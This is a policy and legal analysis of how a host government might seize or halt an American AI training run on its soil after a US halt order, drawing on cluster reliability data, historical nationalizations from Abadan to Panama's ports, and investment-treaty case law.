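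If the operator immediately obeys Washington's order to stop the run, the host will find idle machines. The host could still try to restart the run, but its success would depend largely on whether a usable checkpoint remains on site. A cautious operator told only to stop may keep every checkpoint in case Washington changes its mind. Washington would therefore have to decide at the outset whether to tell the company to remove or destroy the copies abroad as well. If the company did so before host officials arrived, the host would gain some chips but have no run to continue.

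The host gains time if the operator hesitates. The company may doubt that the order to stop the run is legal, owe its customers penalties for stopping, or fear for its staff in the host country. In the pipeline dispute, the French government had more than two months to act before the compressors left. With that much time, a host could pass a law, appoint a manager and find replacement engineers. But a seizure meant to save the run could end it, because most companies would probably stop the run immediately when police entered the site rather than explain to Washington why they had not.

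If Washington warns the operator a day or two ahead, the company can prepare an orderly shutdown. It might fly its staff home and copy the latest checkpoint to the United States. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights might take up about 10 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training, and would take about 13 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. These preparations might alert the host government, though, especially if local employees noticed them.

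A warning that reaches the host has the opposite effect. Washington might consult an ally before sending the order, or officials might quarrel in public for weeks, as they did over the pipeline. The host would then have time to prepare a decree and a team. It could also take the site before a halt order arrived, which would give it the best chance of finding the run intact. But it would then be seizing a working business from a company that had not yet done anything wrong. The host could argue that the matter was urgent, as the German ministry did against Rosneft, but that argument would be much weaker before Washington had given an order.

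For all these reasons, Washington has an incentive to keep its plans secret, even from friendly governments. But an ally that learns about a halt order from an outage is more likely to see it as an insult than as a safety measure.

### When the host wants the run to stop

A host government can stop a run without seizing the data center, even if Washington and the operator want it to continue. It can cut the power, order the operator to stop, or send police to turn the machines off. It might do so because it fears the model, needs the electricity, or objects to what the operator's customers do with the model.

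Governments have shut down cryptocurrency mines, which are data centers full of specialized chips, by cutting their power. In June 2021 officials in Sichuan, a Chinese province with cheap hydropower, told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mining projects within two days. In January 2022 Kazakhstan's state grid company cut the electricity to miners during a power shortage. Neither government needed passwords or technicians. A host government could shut down an AI campus the same way, though it would probably hesitate longer before cutting off a foreign investor worth billions of dollars.

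A host government can stop a run only on its own territory. The Bitcoin network's total computing capacity fell by about half in mid-2021 as Chinese provinces closed mines, but it recovered within months as miners moved their machines abroad or other miners took their place. An AI developer with a copy of its checkpoint could likewise resume a run in another country if it could find enough free chips. A halt order from Washington applies to an American company wherever it has machines, so a host that wanted to end a run everywhere would have to persuade Washington to issue one.

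## Whether a host could keep a run going

Suppose the host government's officials hold the site, the operator's staff have left, and technicians cut the outside network links before anyone could send a stop command. The power and cooling are on, and the run is still going. How long it continues depends on what the machines were getting from the operator and how soon they will need it again.

### Running without the control plane

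Cloud machines can usually keep working after they lose the control plane, the system used to create and change resources such as virtual machines. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes the control plane from the data plane, which runs existing machines. AWS designs the data plane to keep its last settings and carry on when the control plane is unavailable, a property it calls static stability in *Static stability*.

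If a government cuts the link, the effect on the machines is much like that of an outage. AWS says on its customer advice site, re:Post, that existing traffic continues during control plane problems, though physical servers may miss updates such as a new security rule.

Operations that require a change fail first. Nobody can launch a replacement for a broken machine, and some changes depend on distant sites. Creating or deleting a storage bucket (a container for files) anywhere in Amazon's main cloud relies on its Virginia region, because Amazon checks there that no two buckets have the same name, according to AWS re:Post. Having the hardware on site doesn't necessarily help. Amazon sells racks called Outposts that it installs in customers' own buildings. These run the data plane of some services, but their control plane, which handles changes, stays in an Amazon region elsewhere, according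 to AWS's *Zonal services*.

These documents describe ordinary cloud services. A large training cluster often has its own scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, inside the building. A host that could log in to it would have a better chance of keeping a run going. But AWS designed static stability for outages that its own engineers would repair, usually within hours. A host government might need the machines to run for months with nobody repairing the link.

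### Weights, keys and permissions

A running job holds its model weights in the chips' memory. Its checkpoints have to contain more than the weights. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of training systems, also lists the seeds of the random number generators and the state of the optimizer, the program that decides how to adjust each weight. To continue the run from a checkpoint, the host would also need the developer's training code and data.

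These files will often be in the building. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026), Shah and Feldman argue that a spy with physical access to a data center may not need a complex hack to steal a model. They were worried about Chinese companies renting space beside American ones, and a government that holds the whole site would have far better access than a neighboring tenant. A US rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could store the weights of advanced models, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead. Companies can therefore largely decide how much of a model to store abroad, unless an export license or a deal between governments limits them.

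Companies usually encrypt stored checkpoints, which can't be used without the key. An operator can keep the key in the same building or in another country, where the operator can refuse to release it. If the key is abroad, cutting the site's network connection also cuts off access to the key. The run could continue for a while because the chips already hold unencrypted weights, but a single crash or power failure could end it, since the host might be unable to reopen the saved checkpoints.

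A run may also lose its permissions. Cloud programs usually prove their identity with temporary credentials, which often expire within hours. If the service that renews them is outside the country, the run may lose access to its training data even though the chips still work. A host with administrator accounts on a local system could issue new credentials, but the operator has good reason to keep those accounts out of local control.

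### Engineers, parts and updates

Two groups keep a large run going. Technicians on site, often local contractors, replace cables, drives and servers. The host could probably keep these technicians with pay or a requisition order. The engineers who understand the training job mostly work for the AI developer, often in the United States, and a halt order would forbid them to help.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has trained its own models, including Jais, an Arabic and English model released in 2023. Its engineers know how to run a training cluster, but they would still have to learn another company's private code during a crisis. A host could also hire engineers from China, the only country besides the United States with many people who have run training jobs this large. Cuba used Soviet technicians in much the same way in 1960. Chinese engineers working on American chips and an American model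 would probably alarm the US government more than the run itself.

Spare parts might last for weeks or months, and technicians could then strip broken servers to repair others. Software updates can also matter early. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta describe a fault in the built-in software of some storage drives that made the drives refuse to save new data. Manufacturers normally supply fixes for such faults, but those bound by American law might be unable to send them to a seized site.

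### How long a run would last on 100,000 chips

Meta has published unusually detailed records of how often large runs break down. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips. The 2024 Llama 3 run had 419 interruptions, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers at eight chips per server. The newer job was therefore considerably more reliable.

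A cluster of 100,000 chips would have 12,500 servers of eight chips each. If the rate per server stayed at 2.3 per 1,000, the run would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. It would probably break down more often. Salpekar and colleagues' production data for 100,000 chips show a failure every 18 minutes. A cluster that large spans several buildings and has a huge number of network links. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, cites an estimate that even if each link lasted five years on average, the first would fail within half an hour.

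Most interruptions do little harm as long as the recovery software works. The chips in a large training job usually run in step, so one failure stops them all until the software swaps out the faulty server and reloads the last checkpoint. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used automated recovery to keep a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive up to 97% of the time, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

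The table estimates how long a run on 100,000 chips would last, on average, before it stalled because the site lacked something.

| What the site lacks | At 29 interruptions a day | At 80 interruptions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Any way to assign a replacement server | About 1 hour | About 25 minutes |
| Repairs, with 100 spare servers ready | 4 to 5 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Anyone who can trace corrupted numbers | About 3 days | About 1 day |

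The estimates for replacements and repairs use Salpekar and colleagues' finding that 78% of interruptions came from hardware. If only the operator's control plane can assign a new server, the run stops at the first hardware fault. The estimate for spare servers assumes that each hardware fault uses one up, which is pessimistic because a restart fixes some faults.

Tracing corrupted numbers takes the most skill. A damaged chip sometimes returns wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In Meta's 32,000-chip job, this and similar numerical problems caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, so 678 interruptions represent about 74 days of training. At the same rate, a cluster three times as large would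 have a new server develop such problems about every three days.

The three significant interventions by engineers in the Llama 3 run also scale to about one every three days on 100,000 chips. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips in training, attributes six interruptions of that run to silent corruption, which would make the interval about a day and a half. If such faults occur at random, about every three days on average, the host has roughly a one-in-eight chance of getting through a week without one.

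A fault of this kind need not end the run. Local engineers might remove suspect servers in batches until the fault stopped, or restart from an earlier checkpoint. The run might also continue with numerical errors, and the host would not know it was using electricity to train a spoiled model.

Even Meta's own staff struggled to keep training runs going on 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a conventional setup of that size would spend only 44% of its time training and the rest recovering from failures. Meta redesigned its software so that one group of chips could restart while the others continued, which raised training time to 80%. A host would need to inherit software of that quality in working order.

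A host that seized a 100,000-chip run a day or two before it was due to finish would therefore have a fair chance of completing it, if the recovery software could still find replacement servers. With two months left, it would need experts. Smaller runs are much easier to sustain. At the same rates, a run on 10,000 chips would have a numerical fault that needs an expert about once a month. But someone would have to reconfigure a 100,000-chip job to run on 10,000 chips, and it would then take roughly ten times as long.

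### Serving finished models

A cluster that serves finished models can tolerate far more neglect than one that is training a model. Each copy of a finished model runs on a small group of chips, often one server or one rack, and works independently of the other copies. When a server fails, the service loses a little capacity, but the other copies keep answering requests.

If every hardware fault permanently disabled a server, a 100,000-chip site would lose about 22 of its 12,500 servers a day at the lower failure rate and would still have about 85% of its capacity after three months. At the higher rate, it would have about 64%. Real losses should be smaller, because technicians can restart or repair many servers.

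The host would still need a local login system, and usable weights whenever it restarted a copy. It would get no new versions of the model. The developer could no longer watch for misuse or fix a newly discovered gap in the model's safeguards, the kind of problem that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But a ministry that used the model to translate documents might notice little difference for months.

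### Abadan, 1951, and Suez, 1956

Two takeovers in the 1950s tested whether a country could run a complex site after its foreign experts left. In spring 1951 Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, in which the British government held a majority stake. The company's refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Iran invited the British staff to work for its new national oil company, but they refused. The company withdrew its tankers, the storage tanks filled up, and the refinery shut down at the end of July. The last British employees left in early October. Iranian oil output fell from about 242 million barrels in 1950 to less than 11 million in 1952.

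The missing engineers were only part of the reason the Abadan refinery collapsed. Iranian staff got enough of it working to supply the country, but Iran could not export. Britain threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, and the big Western oil companies controlled most of the world's tankers and could pump more elsewhere. In 1952 the British intercepted a tanker carrying Iranian oil, the *Rose Mary*, and brought it into Aden. The main cause of Abadan's collapse, the loss of exports, would also affect a host that hoped to keep renting out computing to foreign companies, but not one that used a data center's models to serve its own ministries.

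At Suez the experts were easier to replace. Egypt nationalized the Paris-based Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Most of the canal's roughly 200 pilots were foreigners. Egypt at first forbade the company's employees to quit, then allowed the pilots to leave, and most of the foreigners did so in mid-September. British and French officials expected traffic to stall. Egypt's remaining pilots worked long hours alongside hastily trained recruits from Greece, the Soviet Union and other countries, and ships kept passing at close to the normal rate. The canal closed only after Israel, Britain and France attacked in the autumn and Egypt sank ships to block it.

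Guiding a ship through the Suez Canal took skill, but many experienced sailors could learn it quickly, and the canal has no locks to maintain. When Egypt nationalized the canal in 1956, Britain and France also had no leverage over Greek pilots. Far fewer people know how to run a 100,000-chip training job, and Washington could threaten many of them with sanctions or the loss of American work.

### Nexperia's two halves, 2025–2026

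The closest modern case of a site that kept running after a break with its head office is Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used an emergency supply law to bar Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an independent administrator control of almost all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the administrator stayed in place, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

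The measures gave new managers control of the head office but not of the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, where workers cut finished silicon wafers into chips and packaged them. The plant handled about half of the group's volume according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025), or about 70% of shipments according to the head of the Chinese business. On October 4 Beijing banned exports of the plant's products. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the head office accused the Chinese managers of ignoring its instructions, refusing to pay for wafers and opening their own bank accounts. The head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on October 26, according to Malay Mail (2025).

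The Dongguan plant was in much the same position as a seized data center. It had the machines, the workers and the local government's support, but a head office abroad controlled key supplies, software accounts and patents.

The break also gave an example of a head office closing accounts. On the evening of March 3, 2026, the Dutch side disabled the office accounts of employees in China, which shut them out of Office 365 and SAP, the software that managed production orders. Orders already in the system went ahead, but for a time staff could not create new ones, according to SemiMedia's *Nexperia China resumes major operations after brief disruption by Nexperia B.V* (2026). AWS's data plane would behave similarly: existing work would continue, but nobody could start anything new. The Dutch side disputes how much damage it did. It told Roos (*Nexperia NL denies frustrating Chinese production*,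 2026) that it had locked no manufacturing systems and that the Chinese staff had fixed any side effects within hours. It also said the Chinese managers had already moved more than 100 computers onto their own network. A host with warning could prepare a data center in the same way.

Replacing the wafers took much longer than replacing the accounts. Nexperia China began looking for Chinese suppliers in late 2025 and made small batches on new, larger wafers by March 2026. Trial production followed in July and August, and the company expected its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Its chief executive said it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back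 with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). The whole group used to ship about 110 billion products a year. If the claim is true, the Chinese business kept up between 55% and 80% of its usual volume, depending on which estimate of its share of that total is right.

Part of that output probably came from stock. The head office estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese unit had enough wafers and finished products to last several months. A data center cannot stockpile computing. China also had its own wafer makers, while no Gulf state makes advanced AI chips. The company could bear a year of rebuilding because its customers would still want the same simple chips afterward, but a training run abandoned for a year would be out of date.

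The split cost both sides. Nexperia's head office wrote off $1.18 billion after losing five Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue has been recovering and reached $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026), but that is still about 25% below its quarterly average for 2024. The Dutch company owns the group's patents and is suing Wingtech, the Chinese unit and Zhang Xuezheng for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

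### Panama's ports, 2026

Panama replaced a foreign operator within days. CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, had run the ports of Balboa and Cristóbal, at either end of the Panama Canal, since 1997. In January 2026 Panama's Supreme Court ruled its concession unconstitutional. On February 23 the government published the ruling and ordered the maritime authority to occupy the ports. The order covered cranes, vehicles, computer systems and software (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It expressly left ownership unchanged, according to bne IntelliNews' *Panama seizes control of strategic ports from Hong Kong’s Hutchison*.

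Officials arrived at the terminals the same morning. CK Hutchison (2026) says the officials told its employees that they would move to a new employer and must not communicate with CK Hutchison, under threat of prosecution. The government gave 18-month contracts to two of the world's largest port operators. APM Terminals, part of the Danish shipping group Maersk, took Balboa, and a company in the Swiss-based MSC group took Cristóbal. Both ports stopped handling containers while the new operators installed their systems, though bulk cargo continued, according to The Maritime Executive's *China and Hutchison Condemn “Illegal Takeover” of Port Terminals* (2026).

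The dockers and crane operators stayed, which helped. Three days after the takeover, APM Terminals announced that all Balboa staff had completed training on the new operating software and that the first container ship would arrive the next day. Cristóbal had not yet restarted. In March the Chinese state-owned shipping line COSCO suspended business at Balboa, according to Maritime Professional's *COSCO Shipping Suspends Operations at Panama's Balboa Port* (2026), so the old operator's home government may still have had some influence over the port's customers. CK Hutchison is claiming more than $1.5 billion from Panama in arbitration, according to gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026).

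Although the decree let Panama use Hutchison's software, APM Terminals installed a standard commercial product, Navis N4. A new operator at a data center could also replace the existing software by wiping the machines and loading its own. That might be the quickest way to get a seized site working and let the host use the chips for its own models. But it would erase the developer's software and the work in the chips' memory, so the host could continue the run only if it had a readable checkpoint and code that could use it.

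Panama also found experienced operators willing to step in. The United States had complained about Hutchison's presence at the canal and had no reason to stop Maersk or MSC from replacing it. If the United States ordered a run to stop, no American cloud company could take over the site, and European ones would risk American penalties. The host would have to rely on a local company such as G42 or a Chinese one.

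### Clouds built to run alone

Some American companies now offer European customers clouds designed to keep working without their American parent companies. European governments wanted protection against US data requests and against a sudden cutoff of service. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Amazon runs it through separate German companies with staff who live in the EU, and keeps its login and billing systems in the EU. Amazon says this cloud can operate indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Selected EU staff have access to a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

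In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it had to suspend those operations. Two local companies, Bleu in France and Delos Cloud in Germany, offer Microsoft services from data centers that they run themselves. Google sells a version of its cloud that never connects to the internet and can run its Gemini models.

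These arrangements remove several of the obstacles a host would face after a seizure. The control plane is in the country, local employees have the permissions, and the code is accessible. In 1982 the US government could punish Dresser's French factory by cutting off American technical data, but a sovereign cloud is meant to hold its own copy of what it needs. The host might not even have to seize the cloud, since ordering the local company and its staff to keep it running could be enough.

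The promises remain largely untested against a direct order from the U.S. government. Amazon still owns its European cloud, and the cloud's local directors would have to choose between obeying Amazon and obeying their own government. The U.S. government might treat the release of Microsoft's backup code to a European partner as an export that needs a license. Either cloud would also gradually fall behind without new chips, parts and security fixes from abroad.

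A copy of the cloud's code does not include the AI models that run on it. If a developer has installed a finished model on an isolated cloud, a host could probably keep serving it for months. To continue a large training run, the host would still need the developer's code, checkpoints and engineers, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft has promised that other companies will leave these behind.

A Gulf government negotiating its next AI campus could ask for the European terms, with the control plane, encryption keys and trained staff all inside the country. Washington could require, as a condition of the chip licenses, that the keys stay in the United States.

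## What investment treaties protect

The owner of a seized data center can sue in the host country's courts, but those courts may be slow or closed to it. Bulgaria's 2025 law barred challenges to the takeover of Lukoil's refinery until the Constitutional Court intervened. In an investment treaty, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and usually each agrees in advance that the other's investors may bring claims against it before an international tribunal instead of the local courts. More than 2,600 such agreements are in force.

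### What a treaty promises

Amazon runs data centers in Bahrain, which has had an investment treaty with the United States since 2001. The treaty, whose text is in the World Trade Institute's *Bahrain* (1999), restricts outright expropriation and "measures tantamount to expropriation or nationalization", a phrase that can cover a takeover in which the owner keeps title. Like most investment treaties, it allows a state to take property if the state acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process of law and pays "prompt, adequate and effective compensation". That normally means the market value just before the taking, plus interest.

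A host government that overrode a halt order could probably show a public purpose, such as keeping its ministries' computing available. If accused of discrimination, it could argue that it singled out the company because of the halt order, not the company's nationality. The due process and compensation requirements would be harder to meet in a takeover carried out within hours.

Venezuela failed on both counts in 2018, when it occupied the local business of Smurfit, an Irish packaging group. Smurfit owned the business through a Dutch company, which sued under the treaty between the Netherlands and Venezuela. A tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's center for investment disputes, ruled on the case in *Smurfit Holdings B.V. v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2024). The award describes how Venezuela's price regulator sent six requests for documents in one day, each demanding an immediate answer,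 and announced the occupation on social media at about the time the inspection began. Smurfit received the written order a week later. The tribunal accepted that fair prices could be a public purpose but found no evidence that Smurfit had caused the shortages the regulator blamed on it. Venezuela had also paid no compensation, which the tribunal said was enough on its own to break the treaty.

Treaties usually require fair and equitable treatment as well. Tribunals have ruled against governments under this standard for acting arbitrarily, harassing investors or breaking specific promises that investors had relied on. If a host had promised in writing not to interfere with an operator's control plane, the operator could base a claim on that promise even if it got the site back too soon to claim expropriation. The full protection and security standard requires the state to take reasonable care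 to protect the investment from violence, for example by sending police when a crowd storms the site. It matters less when the police carry out the seizure.

The Bahrain treaty also covers emergencies. If the authorities requisition an investment during a war or national emergency and cause losses, the state must return the property or pay compensation. An owner relying on this clause would not have to prove that a short requisition amounted to expropriation.

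An investor can bring a claim without a contract with the state, because the treaty already contains the state's consent to arbitration. Each side usually appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides or an outside institution choose a third. Before filing, the investor must notify the government and wait for a fixed period in which the two can try to settle. The wait is three months under the Bahrain treaty and six months under the American trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea. If the host seized a data center during a computing run with three months left, the run could finish before the owner was allowed to file.

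### When temporary control becomes expropriation

A host government that appoints a temporary administrator can say, as Russia did in 2023, that it has taken nothing. Iran made a similar claim after its 1979 revolution, when it appointed government managers to run many companies. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981, had to decide whether those appointments were expropriations.

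Starrett Housing, a New York construction company, was building a large apartment complex in Tehran through an Iranian subsidiary. Most of its 150 American supervisors left during the revolution, and the rest left after Iranian students seized the US embassy in November 1979. An Iranian bank told Starrett to resume work by January 15, 1980, and Starrett replied that the State Department had advised Americans not to travel to Iran. On January 30 the housing ministry appointed a temporary manager under a decree that ended the old managers' authority and barred any legal action to delay the company's work.

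Iran argued that such appointments were a normal way to keep a company open, and that Starrett could have sent managers of another nationality. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1983) agreed that government control of property does not automatically amount to a taking. But it held that a state's interference can make the owner's rights "so useless" that the law must treat them as taken, whoever holds title. It found that the right to choose managers and subcontractors was an essential part of the right to run the project, and that Iran had shown no realistic way for Starrett to return on its own terms. The tribunal dated the taking to the end of January 1980, when the manager took over. It refused to set an earlier date because investors everywhere bear the risk of strikes and even revolutions.

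In the second case, appointing a state manager did not immediately amount to expropriation. Tippetts, Abbett, McCarthy, Stratton (TAMS), an American engineering partnership, owned half of a firm that was designing Tehran's international airport. In July 1979 the government appointed a manager for TAMS's Iranian partner, and he began signing the joint firm's checks alone. TAMS's representatives persuaded him to require two signatures again and to pay them some money they were owed. Cooperation collapsed after the US embassy seizure, and in January 1980 the firm stopped answering TAMS's letters. In *Tippetts, Abbett, McCarthy, Stratton v. TAMS-AFFA* (1984), the Iran-US Claims Tribunal dated the loss to March 1, 1980, more than seven months after the appointment, and awarded TAMS about $5.6 million plus interest.

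Tribunals still use the test from this case, under which government control becomes expropriation when the owner has lost fundamental rights of ownership and the loss is "not merely ephemeral". The measure's actual effect on the owner matters more than its legal form or the government's intentions. A host government that let the American owner keep a say in running the site, or at least answered its letters, would therefore have a better defense than one that shut it out.

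Tribunals have disagreed about how long a seizure must last to count as expropriation. In 2000 one held that Egypt had expropriated two hotels from a British company, Wena, which got them back after about a year. Two years later another found that Egypt had expropriated a Greek company's license to import cement, after an import ban had deprived the company of its rights for at least four months. But in 2000 a tribunal found no expropriation when Canada closed its border to an American company's waste business for more than a year, because the closure had only delayed the business. The company still won damages of about C$6 million under other parts of the treaty.

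The most useful legal test for data centers comes from a 2006 decision on a claim by LG&E, an American energy company, against Argentina. The tribunal said that expropriation generally has to be permanent, but made an exception for investments that depend on certain activities happening at particular times. An AI training run might qualify, because the chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out and a model that is ready three months late may have lost much of its market.

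### How two tribunals judged the same takeover

Two cases against Ecuador come closer to the data center scenario, because the government stepped in after the foreign companies had stopped work. In 2009 Ecuador was seizing oil from Perenco and Burlington Resources to collect a disputed tax. Burlington was American, and Perenco sued under Ecuador's treaty with France. The companies suspended operations in July, and Ecuadorian officials then entered the oil fields and kept the wells running.

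The two companies brought separate cases. Burlington's tribunal held that Ecuador had expropriated the company's investment by August 30, 2009, about six weeks after the officials arrived, because the takeover had become permanent by then. Perenco's tribunal accepted that the state could enter to prevent damage and dated the expropriation to July 2010, when Ecuador ended the oil contracts. A host that seized an idle data center would prefer the second view but could not know in advance which one its own tribunal would take. The argument that entry prevents damage would also be weaker for a data center than for an oil well, which can suffer lasting harm if its operator abandons it.

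### A takeover lasting three months

Suppose a host government appoints a manager for 90 days, finishes the run and returns the site. The owner would have lost control completely, as Starrett did, but would get its building and chips back. The chips might have a useful life of four or five years, of which the owner would have lost about a twentieth. A tribunal would probably not call this an expropriation of the whole investment. The owner would have a better chance with a claim for fair and equitable treatment, especially if it had received no hearing or payment. It could also use an emergency clause like Bahrain's, or argue under the LG&E exception that the lost months were critical.

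The result would be different if the host kept the site. Venezuela's order against Smurfit's main local company, issued on August 23, 2018, was also meant to last 90 days. In September the regulator cut the company's prices by 86%, and Smurfit told the government that it could no longer run the business. In October the labor minister made the occupation indefinite. The tribunal dated the expropriation of the main company to August 23, two days after the inspectors arrived. It noted that the law allowed the occupation to last almost a year and that the order already mentioned the company's "ultimate fate". Tribunals decide years later, when they know the outcome, so if a host extended its 90 days, a tribunal could date the expropriation to the first day.

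A government trying to avoid breaching a treaty could set a firm end date, make an inventory, let the owner's representatives visit and pay a market rent from the start. It could also offer to let the operator resume work at any time. Iran made Starrett such an offer, but the tribunal gave it little weight, partly because the hostage crisis had forced American companies out of the country. After a halt order, the host could make the offer sincerely, and only Washington would be preventing the operator from accepting it. A tribunal might well consider that difference important.

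The loss would also be hard to value. If a site has 100,000 chips that each rent for $3 an hour, 90 days of use is worth about $650 million. If the halt order covered only one run, the owner could have rented the chips to other customers and might claim most of that sum. If Washington had ordered the whole site to close, the chips would have been idle anyway, and the host could argue that the seizure had cost the owner little beyond wear and broken parts.

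Model weights do not fit this calculation, because the host could return the chips and keep a copy of the model. The developer would still have its own copy, but the weights would no longer be secret. Treaties often list intellectual property among protected investments, but no well-known award settles whether weights belonging to a company in California are an investment in the host country.

### Which host countries are covered

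The official treaty lists show that American owners lack a direct claim in most of the countries where US companies run large amounts of computing. Dates in the table are when each agreement took effect, unless noted.

| Host | Agreement with the United States | Can a US investor bring a claim? |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Framework agreement, signed 2004, not in force | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Framework agreement, 2003 | No |
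| Bahrain | Investment treaty, 2001 | Yes |
| India | No investment treaty | No |
| Malaysia | Framework agreement, 2004; trade agreement signed 2025, not in force | No |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement, 2004 | Yes |
| Japan | Friendship treaty, 1953 | No |
| South Korea | Free trade agreement, 2012; friendship treaty, 1957 | Yes, under the trade agreement |
| Ireland | Friendship treaty, 1950 | No |
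| Germany | Friendship treaty, 1956 | No |
| Netherlands | Friendship treaty, 1957 | No |
| United Kingdom | Commercial convention, 1815 | No |
| Canada | USMCA, 2020 | No, since July 2023 |
| Mexico | USMCA, 2020 | Yes, but narrowly |

Most of these entries come from *United States of America*, UN trade agency UNCTAD's list of American agreements and their status as of early 2026. It omits the older friendship treaties, which appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaties and Laws Containing Trader and Investor Provisions in Effect* (2012), a list that American consulates use for visas. The framework agreements mainly set up regular talks between officials and give investors no legal basis to sue.

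American companies have no treaty rights that they can enforce themselves against the UAE or Saudi Arabia, the two largest Gulf hosts for American AI projects. Seizing a data center without compensation would still break general international law, but only the US government could pursue that claim. An operator can negotiate an arbitration clause in its own contract with the host government or a state-owned partner, and in these two countries that clause may protect it better than any treaty.

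Friendship treaties are broad commercial agreements, mostly from the decades after the Second World War. Many forbid taking property without just compensation, but only governments can enforce them, usually at the International Court of Justice. The United States sued Italy there over a factory in Palermo, Sicily, that made electronic components. Raytheon, an American company, decided in March 1968 to close the factory, and on April 1 the mayor requisitioned it for six months to protect jobs and public order. The subsidiary that ran it went bankrupt within weeks. An Italian official annulled the requisition in 1969, but the United States did not bring the case until 1987, and it lost two years later. The judges were not convinced that Raytheon could have closed the business in an orderly way even without the requisition, because the subsidiary was already close to insolvency. After a halt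 order, a host government could similarly argue that the owner would have lost the income anyway.

Under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, most American investors can sue Mexico only for discrimination or for direct expropriation, which means an outright seizure or a formal transfer of title. They generally have to spend up to 30 months in Mexican courts first. Mexico could argue that putting a data center under temporary administration, as Russia did with Danone's business there, is at most indirect expropriation, and the American owner might then have no claim. Companies that have contracts with Mexico's federal government in a few sectors, including telecommunications and power generation, have wider rights.

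The agreement has become less secure. On July 1, 2026, Washington declined to extend it, which triggered annual reviews (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). Mendoza (2026) reported in November, in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, that it remains in force until 2036 unless a member withdraws earlier.

### Claims through a company in a third country

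If the United States has no investment treaty with the host country, an American company may be able to use another country's treaty through a subsidiary there, because many treaties protect any company incorporated in the partner country, whoever owns it. Lukoil, for example, is pursuing its dispute with Bulgaria through its Geneva company, Litasco. European Union members alone have more than a thousand investment treaties with countries outside the bloc, listed in the European Commission's *List of the bilateral investment agreements referred to in Article 4(1)* (2020).

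The outcome of a treaty claim can depend on which company in a group sues. Venezuela seized the American glassmaker Owens-Illinois's two factories there in 2010, and the glassmaker's Dutch holding company won more than $370 million in 2015. Two Venezuelan companies in the same group also brought a case under the Dutch treaty. A tribunal declined to hear it in November 2025, according to UNCTAD's *Venezuela, Bolivarian Republic of*.

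The holding company has to be in place before the dispute it is meant to cover. ExxonMobil moved its Venezuelan business under a Dutch company in 2005 and 2006, while it was already arguing with the government over royalties and taxes. A tribunal let it claim for the later nationalization but not for the earlier royalty and tax disputes. The cigarette maker Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company in 2011, after Australia had announced plain packaging, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its case as an abuse of rights. An operator that set up a new holding company after Washington and the host government had begun to argue over a computing run would risk the same result.

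Some treaties, such as the trans-Pacific trade agreement known as the CPTPP, also let the host deny protection to a company that has no substantial business in its supposed home country and belongs to people from elsewhere. An American cloud company could probably use the CPTPP against Japan or Malaysia if it had a real business in Singapore, but probably not if it had only a registered address there.

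The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that arbitration under a treaty between two member states conflicts with EU law. Owning a German data center through a Dutch holding company would therefore give an investor little treaty protection. Since 2016, India has ended most of its older investment treaties, including those with Britain and the Netherlands.

Even when a claim succeeds, who suffered the loss can be disputed. IISD's *Consent after denunciation* (2026), an analysis of the Smurfit award, reports that Smurfit's former chief executive in Venezuela had testified that dividends went to the Irish parent, not to the Dutch company that sued. The majority did not require proof that money had reached the Dutch company, but the dissenting arbitrator thought the lack of such proof should have defeated the claim for damages.

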